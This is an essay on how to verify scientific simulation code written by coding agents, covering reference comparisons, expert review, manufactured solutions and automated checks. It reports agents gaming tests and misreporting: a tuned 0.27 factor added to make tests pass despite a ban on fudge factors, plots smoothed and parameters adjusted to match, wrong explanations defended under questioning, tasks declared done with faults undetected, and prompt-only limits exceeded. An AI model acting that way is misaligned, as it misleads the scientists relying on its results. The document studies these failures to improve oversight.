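| hifiasm | Speed up a genome assembler | 15% less running time on human data, overlap counts differing by 43 in 10.77 million |
| bayesm | Rewrite a statistics package, then extend it | Rewrite within tolerance, first versions of both extensions defective |
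| HelixForge | Insert known mutations into sequencing data on a GPU | Mean error in mutation frequency cut from 0.076 to 0.034 |
| cyvcf2 | Modernise the build system of a genomics library | Checked with the existing test suite |

HI.SIM supports Mishra-Sharma's view best. The agent found the optimisations, built the test workloads and checked that the output stayed the same, with essentially no human involvement after the first prompt. Because the output had to be byte-identical, nobody had to choose a tolerance, and any difference counted as an error.

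In the other seven projects, people put most of their effort into verification. RustQC's first version took days, but matching the original tools' output took another month. The agent usually noticed the remaining small differences and then called them "acceptable" or "scientifically valid". A reference therefore offers little protection if the agent is allowed to decide which differences matter.

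A comparison that shows high agreement can also leave out whole parts of the output. The rustar-aligner team measured agreement on five properties of each read (a sequenced fragment). When they ran the program inside a full analysis pipeline, they found faults in other parts of the output. One fault added 33 to the quality scores, which doubled the reported average quality. Another dropped data that a later program needed, which made that program's estimates of gene activity worse.

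### The bayesm extensions and a false alarm

bayesm is an R package for Bayesian statistics that economists use to model consumer choice. Its programs are samplers, which draw random parameter values from the posterior distribution, the range of values that remain plausible given the data. Two correct samplers produce different draws, so the team compared averages and accepted gaps of up to 0.25 standard deviations. GPT-5.2 rewrote the package in Rust and met this criterion. People spent less than five hours guiding it, often just by typing "continue".

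The agents then added two features, and the first version of each was wrong. One was HART, a method for modelling differences between consumers, which has its own published implementation. The predictions from the agents' version had a correlation of 0.991 with those of the original, so the team would have missed the fault if it had checked only the correlation. It also compared the coefficients, and the averages for 11 of the 14 differed by more than the tolerance, one of them by 1.2 standard deviations. The original method adjusts its estimates according to each coefficient's scale, while the agents had used one fixed constant for all of them.

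The other feature was a faster family of samplers called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. These should take large steps for parameters with a wide posterior and small steps for those with a narrow one. The agents' code did the reverse because it used the inverse of the variance where it needed the variance. The error had no visible effect in the first model the team tried because all the parameters had posteriors of roughly the same width. Every step was therefore wrong by about the same factor, and the sampler's automatic step-size adjustment compensated. In another model, one parameter's posterior was about nine times as wide as the others, so that parameter received the smallest steps and barely moved.

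Another fault biased a covariance parameter, which the comparison of averages did not cover. The team found the fault with simulation-based calibration, which needs no reference code. The tester draws a "true" parameter value from the model's starting assumptions, generates artificial data from it, runs the sampler on the data and records where the true value ranks among the draws. Over hundreds of repetitions, a correct sampler produces every rank about equally often. The faulty sampler's ranks were skewed toward one end, and they evened out after the repair.

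In HelixForge, an early audit checked whether the edited reads were balanced between the two strands of DNA. It raised a false alarm because of the way it sampled the data, and the agents responded by changing the GPU code. An agent that treats every failed comparison as a fault in its own code can damage correct code, so somebody has to check the comparison too.

The eight projects can't show how often agents succeed, because Li and colleagues collected them after the work was done and describe them as a selected set. OpenAI staff took part in three of the projects, and the report's coordinators did not reproduce every benchmark. Most are genomics tools, and none simulates a physical system by solving its equations.

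Much genomics output consists of letters, positions and counts, which two programs can reproduce exactly. Two versions of a physics simulation rarely agree to the last digit, although the team that modernised GAMESS did require exact numerical reproduction. Koldunov and colleagues got around part of this problem with an intermediate C version of FESOM2. It matched the Fortran only statistically, but it served as a second reference for the C++ version, which had to match the C version bit for bit on a CPU. Any difference at that stage pointed to an error in the parallel code.

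Ports of physics code show that agents can work productively against a reference, but not that they can do so without human oversight. Ocean modellers directed the FESOM2 port and caught subtle errors in the physics, and a human reviewed every milestone of the NICAM port.

### Does the benchmark reach the edited code?

Agreement with a reference is evidence only about the code that the tests run. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation of MCFM from Fortran to C++ that included a check for code that the tests missed. MCFM is a particle physics program that predicts how often collisions produce particular outcomes.

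After an agent translates a file, the workflow deliberately perturbs it and runs the benchmark. A perturbation might look like this:

```cpp
return 1.01 * amplitude;   // temporary: does the benchmark result change?
```

If perturbing a translated file leaves the benchmark result unchanged, the benchmark does not depend on the perturbed code, and its agreement with the Fortran would not be evidence that the translation is correct. If the result changes, the workflow restores the file and checks that the benchmark matches the Fortran value within a fixed tolerance. A file has to pass both steps to count as verified. Files that no benchmark uses get the label "translated but not verified", so people know where evidence is missing.

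This safeguard is useful and takes little effort, but it checks each file only as a whole. Suppose a file has one formula for low energies and another for high energies, and the benchmark uses only low energies. Perturbing the low-energy formula changes the result, so the file can pass even if the high-energy formula is wrong. The test's tolerance can also hide errors. If a routine supplies 0.01% of a total and the test accepts a difference of 0.1%, the routine's result could be five times too large and still pass.

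Dhruv and colleagues ran the same translation task 14 times with different models and software around them, and one file shows how an error can pass. The Fortran original defines names for four levels of precision. In C++, each name should stand for a type of number, but several runs turned it into an ordinary integer:

```cpp
typedef double dp;    // dp is a type: double precision
const int dp = 8;     // dp is just the number 8
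```

Both versions passed every test because the translated code never used the names. The mistake was harmless at that point, but more than 200 files in the original program use these definitions, so later translations might well need them. The specification gave no instructions for handling such a file. In an early run, Claude Code flagged it for human review.

Dhruv and colleagues favour human oversight of agents. Experts write the specification, and only a human can record an approval. The agent translates files in small groups and must stop when three finished groups are waiting for review, or when a waiting group contains a failed file. The experiments also suggest that software should enforce such limits. Agents often exceeded a limit of 30 rounds of model calls when it was only written in the prompt, in one case reaching 67, but none exceeded it when the software enforced it.

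### Untested inputs and new features

The main objection to relying on a reference is that agreement certifies only the inputs somebody tested. There is a good partial answer when the reference still runs, because the agent can ask it for as many new answers as it likes. Suppose a fault affects 1% of the possible parameter settings. A test at one random setting has a 99% chance of missing it, while 300 random settings together have only about a 5% chance:

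0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

An agent can easily run 300 comparisons of a fast solver. But if a fault affects one setting in 100,000, a 95% chance of catching it takes about 300,000 runs with randomly chosen settings. With a climate model, even 300 long runs may take too much computing time. Rare settings therefore need deliberate tests, chosen by someone who knows where the equations or the code change behaviour. Saved outputs are a weaker reference than a running program because they cover only the cases that someone chose to save.

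Real data helps because it contains combinations that nobody planned. The RustQC team found many of its edge cases only with large public datasets. In hifiasm, some of the agent's early proposals set fixed sizes for data structures to suit the small development dataset. Tests on data not used in development guard against such changes.

The reference code may also be wrong. Linck and colleagues apply their physical plausibility checks to the Fortran output as well as to the translation. These checks can catch an implausible reference value, but not a plausible error that both programs share.

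New features are a harder problem because the old program has no answer to copy. Sometimes it can still provide part of one. bayesm had no Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but its older samplers should produce the same averages, and the team used them for that comparison. Mishra-Sharma's solver has a new feature too, since its purpose is to calculate how the predictions change with each parameter. The accuracy he reports is for the predictions themselves. CLASS could provide an approximate check on the rates of change if the agent ran it at two nearby values of a parameter p, a distance 2h apart:

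rate of change ≈ [CLASS(p + h) − CLASS(p − h)] / 2h

If the step h is too large, the formula misses the curve between the two points, and if it is too small, the subtraction loses most of the digits. A new physical process in the solver would be harder still to check, because CLASS could confirm only that the results stay the same with the process switched off. The correct result with it switched on would have to come from the physics, the mathematics or a measurement.

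## The case for a scientist who checks the reasons behind the numbers

A program can agree with its reference and still contain the wrong formula. Suppose the author of the heated-rod program calculates r by dividing by Δx instead of Δx². On a grid with Δx = 0.1, r comes out ten times too small. Multiplying r by 10 makes every test on that grid pass exactly. But on a grid with Δx = 0.05, the same program gives half the correct r, and the rod cools at half the correct speed.

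Someone who knows the heat equation would object to the 10 without running anything, because the derivation contains no such number. Several researchers who have supervised agents argue that scientific code needs this kind of reader, because comparing results with a reference can show that they match, but only a person who understands the science will notice when they match for the wrong reason.

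### A cosmology module in 57 sessions

The most detailed case comes from *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), in which the cosmologist Nguyen supervised Claude Code over 12 working days and 57 sessions. The agent built CLAX-PT, about 2,100 lines of JAX that predict how strongly galaxies cluster at different length scales. Errors of even 1% in these predictions can bias what astronomers infer about the universe from galaxy maps. The finished module matches the reference implementation, an established C program called CLASS-PT, to within roughly 1% on nine output curves.

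Nguyen used most of the safeguards that supporters of reference codes recommend. The tests were written before the code, and all the sessions shared a log. One written rule banned "fudge factors", meaning numbers tuned to make a test pass. Another required tests with several sets of cosmological parameters.

Nguyen counts 15 issues. The agent resolved ten alone, most of which were mistakes in convention or transcription, such as a matrix stored row by row for a library that expects it column by column. He helped it resolve two more faster by noticing that some results had the wrong overall size, which comparisons of the curves' shapes had missed. The last three needed his judgement and all came from the same piece of physics.

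Astronomers estimate a galaxy's distance from its redshift, the stretching of its light. A galaxy's own motion also changes its redshift, which distorts the map along the line of sight and makes the clustering depend on direction. Programs summarise this dependence in a few curves called multipoles, which average the clustering P over direction with different weights L:

P_ℓ(k) = (2ℓ + 1)/2 · ∫ P(k, μ) L_ℓ(μ) dμ, for μ from −1 to 1

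Here k is larger at smaller length scales, and μ is the cosine of the angle to the line of sight. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint ripple in P, and large-scale motions of matter have since smeared it. The program models the smearing with a damping factor, exp(−Σ²k²).

The agent chose a design in which Σ is the same in every direction. The damping factor can then move outside the integral, and the program can use integrals over μ that someone worked out in advance. In a redshift map, however, Σ depends on direction:

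Σ²(μ) = [1 + f(2 + f)μ²] σ_v² + f²μ²(μ² − 1) σ_BAO²

The two σ terms measure how far matter has moved, and f measures how fast cosmic structure grows. The formula gives σ_v² across the line of sight (μ = 0) and (1 + f)²σ_v² along it (μ = 1). The second is almost three times as large as the first when f = 0.7, a realistic value for the epoch Nguyen tested. The damping factor therefore has to stay inside the integral, and no finite set of integrals prepared in advance gives the exact answer.

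The six redshift-space curves were wrong by 8% to 86%, and the agent spent 33 sessions adjusting coefficients within its design. Each fix improved one curve and made another worse. The log kept the agent from repeating an attempt, but the agent could always find another coefficient to try. Nguyen told it that the design might be wrong and asked it to reconsider, but it defended the design and went back to adjusting coefficients.

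The agent made progress only when he named the missing physics, damping that depends on direction. In a single session it replaced the prepared integrals with a numerical sum over angles. The errors fell to 2% or less, and four of the six curves came within 1%. In its first sessions the agent had found both versions of the calculation in the CLASS-PT source and picked the simpler one, so it had not lacked information.

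Nguyen stepped in only after several sessions without progress, about as occasionally as Mishra-Sharma recommends for work like his own cosmology solver. His oversight mattered because he knew which question to ask. Nguyen now suggests calling in a person after five to ten sessions without steady improvement, which would have been around session 30 in this project instead of session 56.

### The factor of 0.27

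After the redesign, two curves still missed the 1% tolerance near the ripple. The agent attached an adjustable number, α, to a correction in the damping formula and tried values between 0 and 1. With α = 0.27, the largest error across all nine curves fell below 1%, every test passed, and the agent committed the change. It did not flag a conflict with the ban on fudge factors because it treated α as a free parameter of an existing formula.

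The theory does have free parameters, so having to fit α was not suspicious in itself, but each legitimate parameter stands for a definite physical effect. Nguyen asked the agent whether α came from the derivation or from the CLASS-PT source code, and it confirmed that α came from neither. The error came from one part of the calculation that still used the same damping in every direction. Moving that part inside the new sum over angles took three lines of code, and all nine curves then passed without any tuned number.

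Nguyen likens the patch to specification gaming, in which a system raises a measurable score while undermining the goal behind it. Training that rewards passing tests could strengthen this tendency. The agent answered his question correctly as soon as he asked it, so he proposes making the question a required step whenever an agent introduces a parameter.

A second grid exposes the false 10 in the rod program, but it is less clear that tests at other parameter values would have made the physicist unnecessary here. The project had included tests at varied cosmologies from the start, but they did not expose α. The patch was exposed when α was set to 0 and errors rose above 1% even in curves that do not involve redshift, a sign that α had been compensating for a fault elsewhere. The varied tests may have been too lenient, or they may not have run in the 50 minutes between the patch and its replacement.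 Nguyen gives no figure for how wrong the patched code would have been at other cosmologies.

### Methane that vanished without a reaction

CLAX-PT had both an expert and a reference code. The project in *False Summit and Silent Drift* had no reference code, and the person operating the agents had a background in electrical engineering and no training in fluid mechanics. The project aimed to simulate the growth of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In this process, methane flows through a hot tube and its carbon settles on copper foil.

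The researcher used GPT-5.4 (later GPT-5.5) in Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to build a model in MOOSE, an open-source framework for simulations that combine heat, flow and chemistry. Asking for the whole model in one prompt never produced a simulation that converged. The researcher then built it in six stages, each with a numerical criterion fixed in advance.

This approach worked, but it produced several "false summits", the study's name for simulations that converge and look plausible while solving the wrong physics. One came from the equation that carries methane along with the gas. The amount of methane passing a point each second is proportional to ρuY, where ρ is the gas density, u its velocity and Y the methane's share of the mass. Working without guidance from the literature, both assistants chose a ready-made MOOSE component that transports uY. Written out, the two forms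 are:

∇·(ρuY) = ρu·∇Y + Y ∇·(ρu)

∇·(uY) = u·∇Y + Y ∇·u

The symbol ∇· stands for divergence, the net rate of flow out of a small region. In a steady flow, as much gas leaves each region as enters it, so ∇·(ρu) is zero and the last term of the upper equation disappears. The upper equation is called the conservative form because it keeps track of mass.

The last term of the lower equation is zero only if the density is constant, as it nearly is in water. In the furnace, the gas warms from 300 to 1,273 K and expands about fourfold, and ∇·u reaches roughly 100 per second. This term then removes methane wherever the gas expands, much as a chemical reaction would.

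A straight tube without reactions or diffusion shows the effect. The conservative form keeps ρuY constant along the tube, and since ρu is constant too, Y never changes. The other form keeps uY constant, so Y has to fall as the gas speeds up:

| | Inlet | Hot zone | Outlet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | 300 K | 1,273 K | 300 K |
| Gas velocity | 3.45 m/s | 14.6 m/s | 3.45 m/s |
| Methane share, conservative form | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
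| Methane share, non-conservative form | 0.25% | 0.06% | 0.25% |

The false loss appears in the hot zone, where the copper foil sits and where real chemistry would consume methane. It disappears as the gas cools, so in this simplified case comparing the two ends of the tube would not reveal the error.

In the actual simulation, which included diffusion and a second dimension, the non-conservative term produced a much smaller dip of about 0.7%, centred on the foil. An attempt to suppress this dip effectively removed the flow's contribution, and methane in the heated zone fell to about 27% of its inlet value, which is the 73% loss that the study highlights. Either pattern could be mistaken for real consumption at the copper surface.

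The study's remedy is a test with the surface reaction switched off. Nothing can consume methane in this test, so any remaining gradient is false. When the researcher changed to MOOSE's equations for gases of varying density, the difference between inlet and outlet in the test fell below 0.01%.

A wrong number can last even longer than a wrong equation. GPT set the inlet velocity to 14.6 m/s instead of 3.45 m/s, and the error survived 13 further prompts. The study's term for this is "silent drift". The criterion at that stage was the ratio of the velocity in the middle of the tube to the velocity at the inlet, which stays the same if both are about four times too high. One line of arithmetic gives the correct value from the flow rate, pressure, temperature and tube width. With the temperature of the hot zone, it gives 14.6 m/s, so GPT probably used the wrong temperature.

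### Explanations that protect a fault

The most worrying episode in the graphene project began with Claude's equation for the share θ of the copper that graphene covers:

dθ/dt = (J_dep − J_etch) / Γ

J_dep is the rate at which carbon arrives, J_etch is the rate at which hydrogen removes it, and Γ is the amount of carbon in a complete layer. J_dep must include a factor that falls to zero as θ approaches 1, because carbon can settle only on bare copper. Claude left this factor out, even though it had repeatedly discussed self-limiting growth.

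A later version restored the factor but inverted a density formula. Coverage then reached 98.5% in half a second, about 200 times too fast. The usual warning signs were missing because the simulation converged, the mass balance was almost perfect, and the coverage was close to its correct final value of 95%.

When the researcher questioned the speed, Claude attributed it to a low Damköhler number, which compares how fast a reaction runs with how fast the gas flow supplies it. Claude gave the same explanation in more detail when questioned further, and kept it through three revisions that had different faults. A rough estimate would have refuted it, because the expected growth time, Γ / J_dep, is on the order of 100 seconds with the published values.

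GPT used similar reasoning to explain why a reaction barely occurred, when the cause was a faulty density formula. With explicit requirements from the literature, the final stage took GPT 2 prompts instead of 23 and Claude 4 instead of 11. But both models still defended wrong results, so asking an agent to justify a suspicious number is a poor way to check it.

### Right results from wrong reasoning

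An agent can also misread a simulation that works correctly. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave agents a finished simulation of a light detector buried in ice, built with Geant4, a toolkit for simulating how particles pass through matter. Muons and electrons both give off light as they travel through ice, and the agents had to find out whether photon arrival times distinguish the two. Eulig ran 20 episodes with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He already knew one measure that works, the share of photons arriving within a nanosecond of the first.

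Muons produce a sharper initial burst of photons than electrons, but in three of the five Claude episodes that began without a hint, the agent concluded the opposite. These agents calculated the share of photons arriving in the first 20 to 25% of each event's own duration. When the particle passed 10 metres from the detector, this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. On the same data, the share arriving within the first nanosecond was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

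The agents' measure depended on how many photons an event contained. Electron events had about eight times as many, so they were more likely to include a few very late ones. If nearly all the photons arrive within 20 nanoseconds and the last arrives at 100, the first quarter of the event lasts 25 nanoseconds and contains almost all of them. At 25 metres, where either particle leaves only about four photons, the share arriving in the first quarter was the same for both.

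In 4 of 20 Claude episodes and 3 of 8 Gemini episodes, Eulig found that the agent's own data supported its result but contradicted its explanation. The conference abstract of *Position* gives 4 of 8 for Gemini, but the full paper counts a fourth Gemini episode as an ordinary failure because its claimed result did not hold up either.

Agents that rejected a false claim from someone else could still make one themselves. Eulig included a false statement about electrons in the instructions for five Claude episodes, and all five agents tested and rejected it. One of them then defended its preferred measure by claiming that muon photons spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.7 nanoseconds at 10 metres. When a prompt required agents to challenge their conclusions, the pattern appeared in none of the five Claude episodes but in both Gemini episodes.

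Eulig proposes using an agent's explanation to predict what will happen under conditions the agent did not use as support, then running the simulation under those conditions. This check flagged four of the seven cases. He found the other three only by calculating the measure he already knew to be good, which a scientist with a new question would not have. He designed both checks after classifying the episodes, so their success rate on new cases is unknown.

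Eulig's agents analysed output and did not edit a solver. The result still matters for simulation code, because a developer who accepts a wrong explanation of why a program works will also be wrong about where it stops working.

### How much expertise the checks need

The graphene project partly contradicts the claim that only an expert can find such faults, because its operator was a novice. The operator relied on hand calculations, conservation balances and published values, and never accepted an assistant's explanation as evidence. Somebody else can thus apply an expert's knowledge by working through a list of checks. The project did have some expertise, though, since one of the study's two authors had already published experiments on this way of growing graphene.

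A list of checks can also contain mistakes. The flow criterion required the velocity in the middle of the tube to be twice the inlet velocity, which is the textbook ratio for a round pipe. But according to the study, all its simulations use a flat two-dimensional slice, and the ratio between flat walls is 1.5.

None of these studies can show how often a scientist is necessary. CLAX-PT is one project with one supervisor, Nguyen, who also wrote the account of it. He intervened only when the agent was stuck, so the record contains no case in which his intuition was worse than the agent's. He puts the defensible number of issues at 13 to 15. The ten "autonomous" events in his appendix include the agent's introduction of the 0.27 factor, which didn't solve any issue. The development log doesn't record who proposed each fix, so the division of credit depends partly on his memory. In the graphene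 study, the operator classified the failures. Eulig classified his episodes alone and claims only that the pattern exists.

Newer models have replaced the ones in all three studies and may well avoid some of these mistakes, but there is evidence that the underlying weakness remains. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) tested agents on operating scientific software, using models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In 18 failed runs, the agent declared the task finished without detecting a wrong setting or a faulty export. The agents had checked row counts and file shapes, which reveals missing data but not wrong values. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* likewise found 71 cases in which an agent's code and its own reference calculations shared an error or an unchecked assumption.

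The need for a scientist also depends on the task. HI.SIM's output was byte-identical, so nobody had to interpret differences, but Li and colleagues report that people remained the main judges of success in their other seven projects.

Some experts contribute most before the agent starts. In *What Agentic AI “Vibe Coding” In The Hands Of Actual Programmers / Engineers*, Rackauckas (2026) describes using agents on SciML, a collection of open-source numerical software. He saw that two differential equation solvers filled in values between time steps with a generic formula, although better formulas already existed elsewhere in the code. He told the agent where to find those formulas, which similar solver to imitate and which tests to consult. He attributes his success to knowing the code and the subject, but he gives only examples and doesn't compare his results with those of less expert users.

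Experts miss errors as well. In *Vibe physics*, Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, describes having Claude Opus 4.5 carry out a particle theory calculation that he was confident he could have done himself. Claude adjusted parameters to make plots match, dropped one source of uncertainty on the grounds that the variation was too large, and smoothed a curve to improve its appearance. Schwartz caught these changes. But Claude had also copied the central formula from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural to Schwartz at first, and he took hours to confirm that it was the problem.

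Schwartz led Claude through the standard cross-checks of his field, such as testing whether a general formula reduces to the known result in a simpler limit. Claude had not identified which checks to run, but once Schwartz named them, it completed each in about five minutes. Every check exposed more mistakes in the equations or the code.

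## The case for automated mathematical checks

Scientists could specify cross-checks like Schwartz's in advance and have software run them after every edit. Many checks in computational science follow from the equations, so they don't require a trusted program for comparison or an expert to inspect the output.

Mathematical checks for simulation code long predate coding agents. In *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (2004), Roy ranked four ways of judging a code. From least to most rigorous, they are asking an expert whether the output looks right, measuring the error against a known solution, checking that the error shrinks on finer grids, and checking that it shrinks at the rate theory predicts. Roy also warned against relying on comparison with a second, unverified code.

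In *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, Roache (1998) wrote that reading source code could build confidence, but that people could read a program "interminably and still not be able to claim verification".

### Working backwards from the answer

Measuring an error requires an exact solution, which most simulation codes lack. The method of manufactured solutions gets around this by choosing the solution first and then changing the equation to fit it. For the heated rod, the tester adds a source term s, which represents heat added or removed at each point:

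∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x² + s

Let the rod have length 1, let u be the temperature above that of the ends, and choose u = sin(πx) e^(−t). Differentiating gives

∂u/∂t = −u and ∂²u/∂x² = −π²u

Substituting both into the equation gives −u = −απ²u + s, and therefore

s = (απ² − 1) u

The tester adds this s to the program, starts it from sin(πx), and compares the computed temperatures at a later time with the chosen formula. No real rod needs to behave this way, because the test checks only the mathematics.

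Roy credits Roache and Steinberg with first proposing the approach, and Oberkampf and Blottner with the term "manufactured solution". Salari and Knupp describe the procedure in detail in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000), a Sandia National Laboratories report. For complicated equations, the source terms fill many lines, but computer algebra software can derive them and write them as Fortran or C code.

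A badly chosen solution tests very little. With u = x, the second derivative is zero everywhere, so the rod program would pass with any value of α. Some classical exact solutions have the same weakness, such as Roy's example of flow between two plates, one of them moving, where the velocity changes linearly across the gap and so the viscous term vanishes. He recommends smooth functions such as sines and exponentials, chosen so that no derivative vanishes and no term dominates the others.

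### Measuring the order of accuracy

The tester runs the program on several grids, halving the spacing each time, and calculates the observed order p from the errors on neighbouring grids:

p = ln(error on coarser grid / error on finer grid) / ln 2

The rod's method should be second order in the grid spacing and first order in the time step, so the tester divides the time step by four each time the spacing halves. This also keeps r constant.

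| | Error at spacing h | At h/2 | At h/4 | Observed order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct second-order program | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 |
| Program with a first-order fault | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 5.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 1 |
| Rod program with r half as large as it should be | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 | Close to 0 |

The first two rows use round numbers to show the pattern. Both programs have the same error on the coarsest grid, so a test on that grid alone could not distinguish them. A crude formula at an insulated end of the rod could produce the errors in the second row. Such a program still approaches the right answer, but it needs 100 times as many points along the rod to reduce its error a hundredfold, while the correct program needs ten times as many.

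The third row gives the error in the middle of the rod at t = 1, for α = 1, a correct r of 0.25 and a coarsest spacing of 1/4. The error barely shrinks because the program is solving a different equation. On the three grids, it computes temperatures of 0.873, 0.833 and 0.823, while the true value is 0.368. Comparing these outputs only with one another would miss the error, because the gap between successive results shrinks by a factor of about four, as it would in a correct second-order program. An agent that reports second-order convergence without using an exact solution has therefore shown that its program converges, but not that it converges to the correct solution.

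Roy describes a full test of two flow codes, Premo and Wind, on five grids from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points. In theory, both codes are second-order accurate. Premo's observed order of accuracy settled at 2 and Wind's settled slightly above 2, which verified both codes for the options used in the test.

A correct program can fail a grid-refinement test if something other than the grid limits its accuracy. In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) ran GEOS, an open-source simulator of underground flow and rock deformation, on a problem with an exact solution, in which water drains from a porous column under load. Doubling the number of cells reduced the largest pressure error only from 1.05% to 0.99%, an observed order of about 0.1. Most of the error came from the time step, and dividing the step by four reduced the error to 0.33%. An agent that refined only the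 grid might have started trying to fix correct code.

Rounding and unfinished iterations can distort the result in the same way, so Roy recommends keeping each of these errors at least 100 times smaller than the error from the grid. Cox warns in *Solid Mechanics Code Verification* that an inexact reference solution can also make a correct code appear to converge badly.

### What a manufactured solution misses

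A manufactured solution helps with verification but not validation. If the rod program leaves out the heat lost to the air, it will still pass if the tester manufactures a solution to the same incomplete equation. The methane equation in the graphene project would also have passed if the tester had derived the source term from the non-conservative form that both assistants chose.

The source term therefore has to be derived from the equation the scientists intended, not from the program. An agent that works out the equation by reading the faulty rod code will find α/2 in place of α, derive s = (απ²/2 − 1)u and observe second-order convergence despite the error.

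Salari and Knupp claim that the procedure can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy, and they used blind tests to show which mistakes it can and cannot expose. Roy adds practical limits. The program must accept arbitrary source terms, initial values and boundary values, which often means changing it first. Every option that alters the equations needs a new source term. The method also assumes smooth solutions, and handling shocks and boundaries between materials was still an open research problem when he wrote. The smoothness assumption matters for weather and climate codes, which contain many thresholds like the one at 233.16 K in CReSS.

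A verified code can produce an inaccurate simulation. Roache stresses that each new problem needs its own grid refinement, because a second-order method can still give a poor answer on a coarse grid.

### Balances, transformed inputs and units

Other checks are less demanding and often work without changes to the program. A conservation balance compares the change in a stored quantity with what entered and left. It works on full-size production runs and exposes amounts that a program loses or counts twice, such as the water lost or double-counted through the ocean model's halo errors. But a balance is a weak check on rates, which is why the rod's total heat did not expose the halved r.

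Taverniers and colleagues found a larger example while developing a system that sets up simulations of underground CO₂ storage. The request was to inject 2 kg of CO₂ per second for 1,460 days, then monitor without injecting until day 3,650. The language model wrote inputs that injected 5 or 10 kg per second and did not stop on time. The mass balance check passed because the stored CO₂ increased by exactly the amount injected. At 10 kg per second for all 3,650 days, the simulated reservoir would receive 12.5 times the requested mass.

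A metamorphic test changes the input in a known way and checks that the output changes as the equations require. Nobody needs to know the correct output of either run. Three such tests suit the rod:

- Reversing the starting temperatures from left to right should reverse the result.
- Adding 10 degrees everywhere, including the ends, should add 10 degrees to the result.
- Doubling the rod's length, with the same number of points and time steps four times as long, should leave the temperatures unchanged.

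The stretching test catches the error in the program that divides by Δx instead of Δx² and multiplies by 10 to compensate. The correct r stays the same because Δt and Δx² both grow fourfold, but the faulty r doubles.

Some symmetry tests are much weaker than others. In *Rules to Tools*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prepared a check for a program that rotates a pattern described by spherical harmonics, which are wave-like functions on a sphere. They tested the check by deliberately reversing the direction of rotation. The faulty program still left the pattern unchanged when the angle was zero, could undo its own rotation and preserved the pattern's overall size. The fault appeared only when the check rotated the pattern by 0.41 radians about a tilted axis and compared the values in four directions.

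Automated unit checking treats units as part of the calculation. Since α is in square metres per second, r = α Δt/Δx² has no unit. If someone drops the square, r comes out in metres, and a checker can reject the line without running the program. The factor of 10 does not change the unit of r, because a plain number has no unit. For the same reason, the checker does not detect a missing factor of 0.5. Legacy code usually stores plain numbers, so someone must first declare the unit of each variable.

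Applied to the rod, with total heat measured over the first step, the checks give these results:

| Fault in the rod program | Manufactured solution on several grids | Total heat | Three metamorphic tests | Units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r half as large as it should be | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Minus sign in place of the first plus | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| −1.9 in place of −2 | Found | Found | Found | Missed |
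| Δx in place of Δx², times 10 | Found | Missed | Found | Found |
| No heat loss to the air | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### Agents with checks built in

Three studies from 2026 built automated checks into agent systems. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) used software to check an agent's plan and results. Ning and colleagues gave agents ready-made checks to run while repairing programs. Taverniers and colleagues left the checking of GEOS simulations to ordinary deterministic code, which handles the same input the same way every time.

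| | Yang | Ning and colleagues | Taverniers and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What counted as failure | A plausible result outside the tolerance when compared with an expert's, without a warning | A final program that fails any part of an independent test | A simulation that fails a required check or lacks the evidence for one |
| Who wrote the checks | Yang, using 12 development problems | The study team, or a language model whose drafts the team reviewed | The lead author, with help from coding agents |
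| The agents' task | Write new programs from descriptions | Repair programs that had failed in earlier experiments | Write or repair input files for an existing simulator |

None of the agents in these studies edited the source of a legacy code, and none of the studies reports testing an agent's edit with a manufactured solution. The case for testing agents' edits this way therefore rests mainly on the method's record with human programmers.

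### The Judge Agent

In Yang's system, one agent turns a scientist's description into a structured specification and another writes and runs the program. Before any code runs, the Judge Agent checks five things: units, boundary and starting conditions, the type of problem, the amount of computing required, and whether the problem has a unique, stable solution that the chosen method can reach. After the run, it checks conservation, symmetry and physical limits. It can send a plan back for redesign up to three times or reject the problem.

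Without the Judge, 56 of 134 results (42%) were silently wrong. The five advance checks cut this to eight, and the checks on the output cut it further to two (1.5%). The 134 cases included the 12 development problems and 50 inputs designed to cause trouble, so the other 72, which were tasks from 12 outside scientists, are the most informative. An independent coordinator collected these tasks before the system ran any of them, and the scientists supplied their own solutions for comparison.

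The system solved 64 of the 72 tasks (89%) with the Judge and 38 (53%) without it. Of the eight tasks it did not solve with the Judge, the Judge rejected three because they had no well-defined solution and two because the wording was ambiguous. Two ran out of memory, and one gave a wrong answer. The system solved 50 tasks when the check for a unique, stable solution was removed, and 60 when the unit check was removed instead.

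The gain on outside tasks is large, but the 1.5% figure is less certain. The study's supplement lists three wrong results that the final checks missed, not two, and names a different language model than the main text does. Yang is the sole author and founded the company that develops the system, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. Researchers without a stake in the product should repeat the experiment.

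Both acknowledged misses involved equations with more than one solution. One was a buckling problem, in which a column under a heavy load bends to one side, but a perfectly straight column also satisfies the equations. A program that returns the straight column can therefore pass checks on symmetry and on how well the equations balance.

### Written rules against ready-made checks

Both groups of agents in the experiment by Ning and colleagues received the same written rules, including the test inputs and tolerances, and both could write and run Python. Only one group also received working checks, so the experiment measures the benefit of having a check ready to run rather than the benefit of checking in general.

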